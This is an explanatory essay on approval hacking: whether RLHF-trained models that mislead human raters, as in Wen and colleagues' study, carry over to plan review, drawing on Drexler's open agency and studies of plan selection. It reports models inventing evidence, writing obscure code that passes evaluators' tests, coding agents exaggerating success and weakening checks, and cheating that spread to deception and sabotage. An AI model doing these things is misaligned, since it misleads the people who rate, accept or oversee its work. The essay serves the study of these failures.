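# Does Approval Hacking on Answers Carry Over to Reviewers Choosing Among Plans?

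## Approval, correctness and the choice among plans

Approval hacking is optimising for people's approval in a way that raises it without a matching rise in correctness or success. It can happen wherever people's ratings determine what an AI system produces. Ratings track good work well enough for developers to rely on them, but raters miss some errors, and an answer with an unnoticed error gets as much approval as a correct one. Researchers have looked for the effect mainly in language models that answer questions or write code. The most direct study is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024).

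Unlike an answer, a plan consists of steps that somebody has yet to carry out, it usually competes with other plans, and its quality may become clear late or never. It is an open question whether approval hacking on answers carries over to people choosing among plans. The question matters in practice because one well-known proposal for using powerful AI safely depends on humans making that choice.

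### Training on human ratings

The standard method of training on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes it in three steps, for a model that summarises Reddit posts. First, human evaluators compare pairs of summaries of the same post and pick the better one. Second, developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which predicts human ratings and takes their place during training. The difference between the scores it gives two summaries represents the log odds that an evaluator would prefer one to the other. A difference of zero means an even chance, and a difference of one means about 73%. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the summarising model until its output scores higher. The reward model is there to save money, since developers want the reward to reflect human preferences but want to ask humans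 less often, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some newer methods train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. These methods depend just as much on what people happened to prefer.

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities. The first is what the developers want, such as a correct answer, which experts without a time limit can establish at some expense. The second is the rating that an ordinary evaluator gives under time pressure. The third is the automatic reward that stands in for that rating during training. A model may exploit flaws in the automatic reward alone, like the summariser that scored well on a word-overlap measure with barely readable text. People reject such output on sight. In approval hacking, the human ratings rise too. Wen and colleagues call this harder to achieve,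 because the model never observes human ratings directly in training, and more harmful, because evaluators accept bad output they would otherwise have rejected.

A little arithmetic shows why approval figures cannot settle the matter by themselves. Let *c* be the share of outputs that are correct, *t* the share of correct outputs that reviewers approve, and *f* the false positive rate, meaning the share of wrong answers, or of plans that fail, that reviewers approve. Then

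approval = *c* × *t* + (1 − *c*) × *f*

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and reviewers approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is then 60%. If training raises the false positive rate to 60%, approval rises to 70% without any more answers being correct. But approval would also reach 70% if reviewers accepted every correct answer and still caught as many wrong ones as before, perhaps because the model explained itself better. That would be little cause for concern. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator needs a measure of correctness that does not depend on the reviewers, and needs to look at the wrong answers separately.

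### Planner, reviewer and executor

The planner is the system that proposes plans, the reviewer is the person or model that chooses among them, and the executor is the person or system that carries out the chosen plan. A plan's outcome is what it achieves when someone carries it out. The outcome corresponds to the correctness of an answer, and it has to be measurable independently of the reviewer's opinion.

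Eric Drexler makes the fullest case for organising AI in this way in *The Open Agency Model*, an essay from early 2023. He proposed an "open agency" in which generative models produce many different proposals, a variety of critics help to select among them, and task-oriented agents implement the selected ones within schedules and budgets. Most proposals are discarded. Drexler offered this as an alternative to the common picture of advanced AI as one agent that forms its own goals, makes plans nobody can read and then acts on them. He had large undertakings in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, though he thought the pattern also fitted ordinary tasks such as planning a trip. The architecture describes roles, and one very capable model could in principle fill all of them.

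Drexler's later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (January 2025), says more clearly that humans choose among the plans. Models compete to write proposals and critiques, and AI systems that compete to identify problems advise the people choosing. Other systems monitor the execution and report back so that people can revise the plan.

Much of Drexler's argument for the safety of this arrangement is that many diverse systems with opposed tasks and limited channels of communication will find it hard to conspire against the people they serve. That may well be right, but approval hacking doesn't require a conspiracy. A single planner that has become good at writing what reviewers like is enough, and the critics may share the reviewers' tastes if their developers trained them on similar ratings. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's retrospective on the series that includes the 2025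 essay, lists reward hacking among the real risks that remain and classes it as an engineering and governance problem.

Two readers of the 2023 essay debated a similar point in the comments. One objected that optimisation pressure would persist inside an open agency even if every component were mostly aligned, and gave the pursuit of larger budgets as an example. The other replied that the pressure runs the other way, because every wrong or deceptive output leaves a record, and people stop using a model once they catch it producing one. That reply holds if people do catch such outputs, as they often will when they can look up the answer. Whether they catch a bad plan depends on how and when its failure becomes visible.

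### Two plans for moving a database

Suppose a company wants to move its customer database to a new provider, and a planner offers two plans. Plan A has fourteen steps, including a recovery test that takes a day, in which a technician restores a backup onto a spare machine and checks that all the records are there. Plan B has nine steps, a clean timetable and a paragraph on risks with a commitment to nightly backups, but it omits the recovery test.

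The reviewer sees two documents. Plan B reads better and finishes sooner. A reviewer who remembers to ask about backups finds a paragraph about them. Nothing in plan B is false, so checking each statement would turn up no error.

The omission shows only if the company needs to restore its data and can't. That could happen on the night of the move, or eight months later, when few people would trace the loss to the choice between two plans. It may well never happen, in which case the company will record plan B as a success. An experienced engineer carrying out the plan might also add the missing test without telling anyone, and the planner would then get credit for the engineer's work.

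### Three ways to end up with the worse plan

Even if plan A is likely to work better than plan B, the reviewer may still choose plan B, for reasons that are easy to confuse with one another.

Reviewers make mistakes no matter who wrote the plans. A tired manager could overlook a missing recovery test just as easily when reading two proposals from human consultants. Such mistakes occur even when nobody is optimising anything, and they set a baseline false positive rate. Finding that reviewers approve bad plans is therefore not enough to show approval hacking.

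Choosing the top-rated candidate makes matters worse, even with reviewers who are right on average. This is selection pressure: the effect of picking the highest-rated candidate from a set, with no change to the planner. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set out the simplest version, in which a rating equals true quality plus an independent random error. A plan can come top because it is good or because the error happened to favour it, and usually both have helped. If quality and error follow normal distributions and the errors average zero, the expected quality of a plan is

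average quality + (rating − average quality) × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of quality and E the variance of the error. With an average of 50 and equal variances, a plan rated 80 has an expected quality of 65. The reviewer should expect some disappointment.

She should still take the plan rated 80. Under these assumptions, expected quality always rises with the rating, so the top-rated plan remains the best choice. This conclusion can fail when the error is not independent of quality. For example, leaving out the recovery test raises plan B's rating by making it shorter, but lowers its quality by making it riskier. If enough of the variation among candidates is of this kind, the highest-rated plan can be worse than one picked at random.

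Training pressure changes the planner itself, because training reinforces the outputs that won approval. After many rounds in which the reviewer prefers plan B, the planner writes more plans like plan B. Eventually both candidates may lack the test, leaving even a careful reviewer with nothing better to choose. Selection can only pick out flattering mistakes that the planner already makes occasionally, but training can make them common. The damage remains even when the planner offers a single plan. This can happen without any intention to deceive, as long as there is an exploitable cue, a feature that predicts approval but not the outcome. A reassuring paragraph about backups could be such a cue.

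When reviewers' errors are random, selection still favours lucky plans, but a planner can't learn to exploit the errors because no feature of a plan reliably earns undeserved approval. A planner can learn to exploit systematic errors, for example by writing short plans if most reviewers like them. The distinction is somewhat less clear with a reward model, because a model fitted to a limited number of ratings will reproduce some of their random errors as if they were stable preferences, and training can then exploit those.

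Selection and training pressure can also occur separately in practice. An operator who applies a fixed planner to a series of problems, as Drexler recommends, puts only selection pressure on it. Training pressure begins once the operator trains the planner on the record of accepted and rejected plans, which is tempting because the record accumulates without extra work. Even a fixed planner may have habits of persuasion from its first plan onward if its developers used RLHF on ordinary questions and answers. Carrying over can therefore mean either that approval of plans produces the same effect anew or that a model retains what it learned from approval of answers. Evidence that one happens would not establish that the other does.

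### What changes between answers and plans

Four differences bear on whether the effect carries over, and it is not obvious that all of them make things worse.

A reviewer can compare an answer with the text it came from, or run a program and look at the output, but judging a plan means predicting events that have not happened. A rating given before the consequences are known is a foresight judgement, and one given afterwards is a hindsight judgement. The two can differ sharply, even among experts. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training agents that act over many steps, gives the example of the Go match between the program AlphaGo and the grandmaster Lee Sedol, in which top players first thought one of the program's moves was a blunder and after the game called it brilliant. *MONA* favours training on foresight judgements for safety reasons, but acknowledges that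 an agent trained this way still has an incentive to make the rater believe that an action will turn out well. It also observes that plans are easier to evaluate than to generate and execute. If that is true of the plans under review, reviewers may judge them better than we would expect, given that they have no results to check.

There are also more candidates when reviewers choose among plans, because a factual question has few defensible answers, while a team can move a database in hundreds of ways that differ in order, timing, staffing and precautions. More candidates mean stronger selection pressure, and more varied plans give a planner more cues to exploit. On the other hand, comparing plans helps the reviewer judge each one. Someone who reads plan B alone may never think of a recovery test, which plan A includes. How much this helps depends on whether the planner still produces plans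 like A.

A developer can check an answer against a key the same day, but may wait months to learn whether a plan for a migration worked and years to learn whether one for a drug did. Until then, the developer has only foresight judgements, and may train on thousands more approvals before learning of the first failure. Other causes have usually had time to affect the outcome by that point, so it takes some work to decide whether the plan was at fault.

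If the company carries out plan B, nobody learns how plan A would have turned out. A complete record of executed plans would show the results of the chosen plans, but not whether the reviewer chose well, because it would leave out the rejected ones. The remedy in principle is counterfactual execution, which means carrying out the rejected plans as well as the chosen one and comparing them all. A team could just about do this for a database by making two copies of the system, migrating each by a different plan and breaking both on purpose to see which one recovers, but to compare two plans for a factory, a company would have to build the factory twice.

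## What experiments on answers and code found

Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) trained small language models on two tasks with known correct answers and had people judge the output from before and after training. Approval rose on both tasks while correctness hardly changed. The study is the main evidence that approval hacking can arise from ordinary training, without researchers trying to provoke it. It is disputed because a later team found serious faults in part of the training set-up.

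### Tasks, rewards and evaluators

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Wen and colleagues kept only two answer options per question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already established which option was correct. The other task used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests. Each test automatically runs the program on a given input and compares the result with the right one, and a problem had 34 tests on average.

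Wen and colleagues used LLaMA-2-7B for questions and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programs, each with about seven billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate existing answers and programs. They then applied proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and compared each model before and after PPO.

Wen and colleagues tried three reward signals. For the questions, one reward model imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments on the same task. Another learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' outputs and pick the better one. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers watched how their evaluators worked. The evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore rewarded a program for passing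 the two easiest tests in the collection. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between one evaluator and another (0.63). The correlation between the verdicts and whether the program was actually correct was lower, at 0.49.

Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had dropped careless or inaccurate candidates after a practice round, and paid more for correct verdicts. The evaluators did not know which version of a model they were judging, and nobody saw the same question twice.

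### More approval for wrong answers

The table gives the results for 250 questions on each task. The error rate counts every mistaken verdict, including the rejection of correct output.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of answers to this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| General preferences, same task | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
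| Two easiest tests, programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase cannot come from one version having failed on harder questions. In the first setting, the evaluators did worse than chance.

The approval and error figures together give a rough estimate of how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Approving a wrong answer raises both figures, while approving a correct one raises approval and lowers the error rate. If correctness stayed level, the increase in approved wrong output is therefore half the sum of the changes in approval and error rate. In programming that is about 14 points, which is the entire rise in approval. With the general reward model it is about 8 of the 9.4 points. With the task-specific reward model it is nearly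 11 points, more than the whole rise, so evaluators must also have approved fewer correct answers than before. Better explanations of correct work would be a harmless cause of higher approval, but they account for very little of the rise here.

Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators in the first setting, 76% in the second and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators could not have produced the result. With only ten programmers, the increase in programming was barely significant (p = 0.049). Evaluators did not try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. On the questions, they also became more likely to endorse a wrong answer with complete confidence.

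### What made the wrong answers convincing

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, its quotations were sometimes nonsense or supported the other option, and it might start by defending answer A and finish by defending answer B. After training, each argument defended one answer throughout. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the statistics persuaded the evaluator. Elsewhere the model quoted real fragments of the passage selectively, which is harder to catch because an evaluator who looks up the quotation will find it. Some arguments were coherent except for a subtle error about cause and effect.

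The wrong programs changed in a similar way. Before training, a faulty program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, faulty programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one pair that Wen and colleagues describe, the later program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier one 58.3%, yet the evaluator accepted the later one. It was also harder to read. The earlier program put its central check into a separate function, where the evaluator could find the mistake, while the later one used nested loops and no helper functions. Evaluators couldn't follow the logic, so they relied on their tests, which training had taught the model to pass. The later programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

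Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the faulty programs with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity as input. The same kind of probe works almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. This is possibly because the RLHF-trained model learned habits that won approval without representing the result as false, in which case a probe for lies would have nothing to detect.

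### Training on correctness instead

Reinforcement learning might make errors harder to spot whatever the reward, by making a model more fluent. To test this, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward and had people judge the output on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the original rewards. Because the training method was the same, the result suggests that the original rewards caused the larger increase.

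The control leaves open which property of the reward was responsible for the harm. On the question-answering task, the correctness reward did not depend on the argument, so training did not push the model to improve its explanations, and many evaluators were left unsure. The control therefore shows that the harm does not arise when persuasion goes unrewarded, but not what happens when the reward favours persuasive arguments and also reliably penalises wrong answers. The comparison is cleaner on the programming task, which has no separate argument, and there the evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

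### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend the experiment and ended up criticising it. They noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, to about 98% of questions. The published code suggested an explanation, because it cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before the model saw it. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the originals, it judged that 86 to 88% no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models did not see the passage. The model usually could not find the right answer and the reward models could not recognise it, so almost the only way left to increase the reward was to argue more convincingly.

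Chandna and colleagues then repaired the general-preferences setting, one of the three. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they put the shortened passages back and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

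Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that many companies, unlike the largest laboratories, may lack the computing power to avoid this. They had kept the passage from the reward model on purpose, to represent people who have no time to check a long source. The second point is somewhat persuasive, but their paper mentioned neither choice and presented the set-up as standard practice, which is hard to accept when the model usually can't see what it needs to answer the question.

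The critique considerably weakens the question-answering results as evidence about well-run training, and the programming result less so. In the programming experiment, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut off, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics write in the LessWrong version that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users.

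Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the human study in their repaired experiment, and nobody else appears to have done so. That study is the most important measurement for approval hacking, because a model with 72% accuracy still gets 28% of its answers wrong, and people might approve those more readily than before. The run with shortened passages is ambiguous as well. The critics counted reward hacking as absent because accuracy did not fall, but approval hacking can occur without a fall in accuracy.

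A planner often lacks the facts that will decide whether its plan works, and a reviewer cannot look up the outcome. In the database example, neither may know whether the old backups can be restored. The fault in Wen and colleagues' experiment seems to have created a similar situation by accident, since the writer usually could not know the answer and the judge could not check it. Their question-answering results may therefore be better evidence about this kind of plan review than about ordinary question answering, but this is an untested analogy.

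### Conditions behind the result

Every question and program had a correct answer, which Wen and colleagues used to expose the effect, but their main training runs did not directly reward correctness. Developers who have such answers would normally train on them. Approval is a more tempting reward when no answer key exists, but investigators would then also struggle to notice that anything had gone wrong.

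The evaluators also judged only one output at a time, and they could not ask the model questions or compare a bad program with a good one. Three minutes is very little time for a passage of 5,000 tokens. The evaluators stated their confidence on a five-point scale, but the analysis reduced each rating to a yes or a no. Wen and colleagues list this binary verdict as a limitation and suggest that more detailed feedback might be harder to exploit. They also didn't vary the evaluators' skill, so it remains unknown how much better an expert with several hours would have done.

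Finally, all the pressure came from training. The evaluators saw one output from each version of the model, and nobody selected the best of several candidates, so the experiment doesn't measure what selection pressure adds.

### How optimisation amplifies what raters like

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what a user believes even when the user is wrong, is a closely related effect. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out mathematically when training on human preferences increases it, so their account depends less on the details of one experiment.

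The analysis starts from RLHF's goal of raising the reward without moving too far from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(β × reward), where β is the strength of optimisation, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0.5 for correcting. With β at 2, agreement rises to about 54%. With β at 4, it rises to about 76%. The raters' preference is the same in both cases, but stronger optimisation changes the model's behaviour more.

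In general, let *g* be 1 if a response has the unwanted feature and 0 if it does not. Then

change in how often the feature appears = Cov(*g*, e^(β × reward)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance across the original model's responses and Z is the average of e^(β × reward). Under weak optimisation this comes down to a comparison of averages: the feature spreads if responses that have it earn more reward on average than responses that lack it. Under strong optimisation the extremes dominate. A few agreeing responses with exceptionally high rewards can then make agreement spread even if agreeing responses score worse on average.

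The size of the change also depends on how varied the original model's behaviour is. If a model almost never agrees with a false belief, optimisation has little to amplify. Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to bias in the people who supplied the comparisons, and show that a single measure of that bias determines whether the reward model will favour agreement. Such gaps were common in their computational experiments and shifted behaviour in every configuration tried. They also derive a similar condition for picking the highest-scoring response from a set, so the mechanism applies to selection as well as training.

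The formula is not specific to agreement, so the feature *g* could instead mark plans that lack a recovery test. A developer could rate a sample of plans before any training and check whether those without the test earn higher ratings on average than the planner's other plans. The remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose is harder to apply to plans. They add a penalty for agreement to the reward, which is possible because they know that agreement is the problem. A developer would have to realise that a missing recovery test matters before penalising it. The formula also describes an ideal solution that real training only approximates.

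### Preferences that people do not notice changing

Shapira and colleagues assume that raters' preferences are steady, though perhaps biased. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) questions whether they are steady. Wu asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI responses and explain each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. Psychologists call this choice blindness. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then defended the muddled alternative as "specific and accurate" after the swap.

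This suggests that a rater's stated reasons are weak evidence of what drove the rating. The original choices may still have been right, since people can choose well even if they later remember the choice poorly. A company that asks its reviewers to justify their choice of plan should not rely heavily on the justification as a safeguard.

AI judges had weaknesses too. Wu tested fifteen language models, and nine almost always objected when told calmly that they had preferred the response they had not chosen. But most models gave way under explicit pressure to change their minds. The median rate of giving way was 91.4% across the thirteen models in that comparison.

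Wu also tested how unreliable ratings affect a reward model by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a growing share of the training data. With 10% of the labels swapped, the model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell by only 0.9 points, too little for most developers to notice. At 50%, the labels carried no information, and choosing the response with the highest score was no better than choosing at random, even though the scores of the chosen responses kept rising as the number of candidates grew. The model also increasingly favoured longer responses, so random label errors had left it relying on a cue that can be exploited. However, Wu swapped the labels artificially and did not measure how many real labels are wrong.

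### Reward hacking and persuasion in current models

The models that Wen and colleagues trained are very small by 2026 standards. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects evidence on much more capable models. Most of it concerns automatic tests and involves no human approval. For example, the software company Cursor used an auditor model to review 731 attempts at programming problems by Claude Opus 4.8. The auditor classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out. Such cheating becomes approval hacking when a person accepts the work because the tests passed.

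Rogero's evidence from ordinary use is more directly relevant to the question. The research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found high rates of both and classed nearly 2% of sessions as severe. Such exaggeration misleads whoever decides whether to accept the work, but the finding doesn't establish that training on approval caused it.

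A harmless case shows more clearly how a cue can spread. A reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality happened to score responses higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on it mentioned them more often, OpenAI used some of their output to train further models, and the habit grew. A habit of leaving out expensive precautions would be much harder to see in the text than mentions of goblins.

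Rogero also describes an experiment in which Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks became more inclined to deception and sabotage elsewhere. RLHF removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. If that pattern is general, good conduct in chat is weak evidence of good conduct in longer work, including multi-step plans. Evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often is mixed. Cursor found that they generally do, except for the GPT models, while results from a benchmark for long programming tasks showed the opposite.

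Current models can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. AI moved opinion 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary members of the public, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters who had helped choose the topics, had prepared in advance and could earn bonuses. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

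These experiments do not show approval hacking, because Hackenburg and colleagues told the systems to persuade and because a policy opinion has no correct answer. But they do remove one reason to doubt that approval hacking could happen, which is that models might not be persuasive enough to win over an attentive adult.

When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to replies of roughly human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. Without those limits, the AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. A planner could have the same advantages, since it can write a plan many pages long and produce another in seconds. A company could limit the length of the plans it accepts, but in the database example the shorter plan was the one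 without the recovery test.

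## How well reviewers can tell a good plan before it is carried out

A reviewer choosing among plans has to predict how each would turn out. The outcome depends on the steps, on who or what carries them out, and on conditions at the time, but the reviewer can usually read only the steps.

A plan's chance of success can depend heavily on who carries it out. Suppose a plan works only if every step goes right, and each step has the same, independent chance of going right. At 98% per step, the fourteen-step plan A for the database succeeds about 75% of the time, and the nine-step plan B about 83%. With a careless team that gets each step right 90% of the time, the figures fall to 23% and 39%. This is a reason to prefer the shorter plan, but the calculation treats all slips alike, and one of plan A's extra steps is there to catch the slip that would lose the customers' data.

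### Where the forecast can fail

The simplest fault in a plan is a wrong step. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for finding the average number of branches per foot across several trees. One step was to divide the average number of branches by the average height. For a 10-foot tree with 20 branches and a 20-foot tree with 100, that gives 4, but the right answer is 3.5. A reviewer can find such a mistake by reading closely, and so can some language models. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) had models check sequences of actions for errors. The best pairing of judge and planner caught 90% of the errors, while another judge raised few false alarms but missed about a third of the errors in plans written by people.

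A missing step, such as the recovery test missing from plan B, is harder to find because the reviewer has to know what a complete plan would include.

A plan can also have every step present and correct but rest on a false assumption about the world. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a trivia question about the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces originated. Users preferred a plan that looked this up with a single search, but when one of them tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The rival plan split the search in two, and everyone who followed it answered correctly. Only a reviewer who knew how the search tool handled long queries could have foreseen that the first plan would fail.

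Finally, the executor may carry out a sound step badly. In the same study, users following one plan had to multiply a price by the number of letters in "Jessica", and one user counted six letters instead of seven.

AI executors also often drift from the plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three language models write plans for a generic agent that decides on one action at a time. On three sets of tasks (simulated household chores, web navigation and software repair), the agent carried out all the steps in the planned order in only 12 to 45% of runs. On a fourth set, also on the web, it did so in 42 to 68%. It followed long plans least often. For one model on web navigation, the share of runs that followed the plan fell from 73% for the shortest plans to 6% for plans of more than ten steps.

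Oota and colleagues also built executors that enforce the type of plan the model has chosen, which raised success on the household chores from 48% to 92%. Some of that gain probably came from extra attempts, since the type that worked best there involves trying several plans and keeping the most promising run. Even so, the result shows how much a forecast can depend on the executor. A reviewer who approves a fourteen-step plan for a generic agent may be approving a sequence of steps that the agent won't follow.

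### Testing both plans in a pair

Balepur and colleagues directly measured how well people choose between plans. They built an interface called Planorama and collected 300 questions, half of them maths word problems and half trivia questions that require several facts in a row. Four language models wrote 600 plans, two for each question. The plans averaged about three steps and gave guidance without revealing any answers.

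The study had 126 users. Before answering a question, most of them saw both plans and picked the one they expected to help them answer more accurately and quickly. The interface then gave them one of the two at random, regardless of their choice, and revealed it step by step. Users had three minutes to answer, with a calculator for maths and a search tool for trivia. The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 executions, or eight to nine executions per plan.

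Because of the random assignment, people carried out unpopular plans as well as popular ones, which makes this a small case of counterfactual execution. No user could try both plans for the same question, however, because after the first attempt they would know the answer. A strong user might also succeed with a poor plan. To allow for differences in skill, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each combination of question and plan as a test item with its own difficulty:

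probability of a correct first answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ × (skill − difficulty)))

Here γ measures how sharply the item separates strong users from weak ones. A user whose skill equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A similar equation models the time taken, using only correct answers. Of two plans for the same question, the one with the lower difficulty counts as more helpful.

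The table shows how often each predictor picked the more helpful plan. The six reward models were publicly available, and the agent was GPT-4o, which carried out the plans with the same kinds of tools as the users.

| Predictor | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Preference of most users | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Success of the GPT-4o agent with each plan | 57.3% | 62.7% |
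| Reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

Random guessing would score 50%, and no predictor reached 63%. With 150 pairs in each subject, guessing would score between about 42% and 58% in 95% of trials, so the users' preferences were not detectably better than guessing. The result also held when the researchers ranked the plans by accuracy alone or by time alone.

Users may still be somewhat better judges than the table suggests, because eight or nine attempts give only a rough measure of how helpful a plan is. Suppose users recognise the better plan 70% of the time, and the study's labels are also right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, users and labels will agree in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pairs.

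Balepur and colleagues also made a comparison that avoids this problem because it needs no label for the better plan. They checked whether users did better when they were randomly assigned the plan they had picked. In general, users were neither more accurate nor faster with that plan. This also rules out the possibility that each user could tell which plan suited them personally, even though the majority vote didn't identify the better plan. The comparison doesn't show how often the two plans differed much in quality.

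### A majority for the worse plan

Most users preferred the less helpful plan in 129 of the 300 pairs. One of these pairs was for a question about a basketball player who scored 345 points in 15 games, including four free throws and five two-point baskets per game. Users had to find how many three-pointers she averaged per game.

Most users picked the plan that works with totals for all the games. It subtracts 60 points for free throws and 150 for two-pointers from 345, which leaves 135 points, or 45 three-pointers, or 3 per game. The other plan first divides 345 by the 15 games to get 23 points per game, then subtracts 14 for free throws and two-pointers, which leaves 9 points, or 3 three-pointers. Both methods are correct, but everyone who followed the per-game plan got the answer right the first time, compared with 30% of those who worked with totals.

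Balepur and colleagues suspect that users chose the more familiar method, since common advice is to add things up before dividing. Checking the steps for errors would not have helped, because there were none. The plans differed in how easily people made mistakes while following them. This seems to have been typical. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts that users and the GPT-4o agent made with the least helpful plans, and most of the failures came from executing valid steps poorly.

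### The cues behind the votes

To find out what attracted votes, Balepur and colleagues measured five surface features of each plan: number of steps, words per step, overlap in wording with the question, variety of vocabulary and ease of reading. They then tested how well differences in these features between two plans predicted which plan people preferred and which one helped more.

The features explained about 12% of the variation in users' preferences in maths and 14% in trivia. For model judges (GPT-4o and the reward models together), the figures were 37% and 58%. But the same features explained essentially none of the variation in how much plans helped users in maths, and about 5% in trivia. Part of this contrast may arise because helpfulness was measured roughly, which makes it harder to predict. Still, the features would have given a writer some idea of how to make a plan popular,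 but very little idea of how to make it helpful.

Whether the number of steps was a good guide to a plan's helpfulness depended on the task, and reviewers differed in how they used it. In maths, users preferred plans with fewer steps, although the number of steps had no detectable relation to helpfulness, so a planner could exploit that preference. In trivia, users also preferred fewer steps, and the shorter plans did help them more. The model judges preferred trivia plans with more steps, even though extra steps made plans less helpful both to users and to the GPT-4o agent. A planner trained on those judges' approval would probably write longer and worse trivia plans.

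The judges also responded to wording. In trivia, both users and models preferred plans that repeated words from the question, and models did so in maths too. In maths, both groups preferred plans with a narrow vocabulary, perhaps because lines such as "calculate x" and "calculate y" look orderly. For one maths question, every user chose a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer. The other plan was correct but ended with a redundant instruction to round the result, which may have put users off.

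### When poor judgement becomes an opening

Near-chance votes are only noise unless a planner can predict them from cues it can exploit. In Planorama, the votes were partly predictable. GPT-4o chose the plan most users preferred in 67% of maths pairs and 69% of trivia pairs, but it chose the more helpful plan in 59% and 56%. A system could therefore be better at predicting which plans people would like than which would help them, and training on approval would reward it for predicting what they like.

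A judge can also fail by scoring every attempt the same, which gives a planner nothing to exploit. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) considers planners trained on a reward that combines a model judge's score with success in execution. It proves that if the judge gives every attempt at a problem the same score, the reward ranks the attempts purely by their chance of success. Such a judge adds no information, but it does not reward the planner for including a particular cue either. A judge that strongly and consistently favours certain features can do more harm, even though it can look more useful.

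Adding more judges helps only if their preferences differ. The six reward models in Planorama agreed with one another on 73 to 91% of plan pairs, probably because their developers had trained them on similar data. They were also worse than chance at predicting which plan would help the GPT-4o agent, choosing correctly in only 35 to 43% of pairs. The critics in Drexler's open agency could also share preferences, although critics that look for specific faults may do better than models that give a general score.

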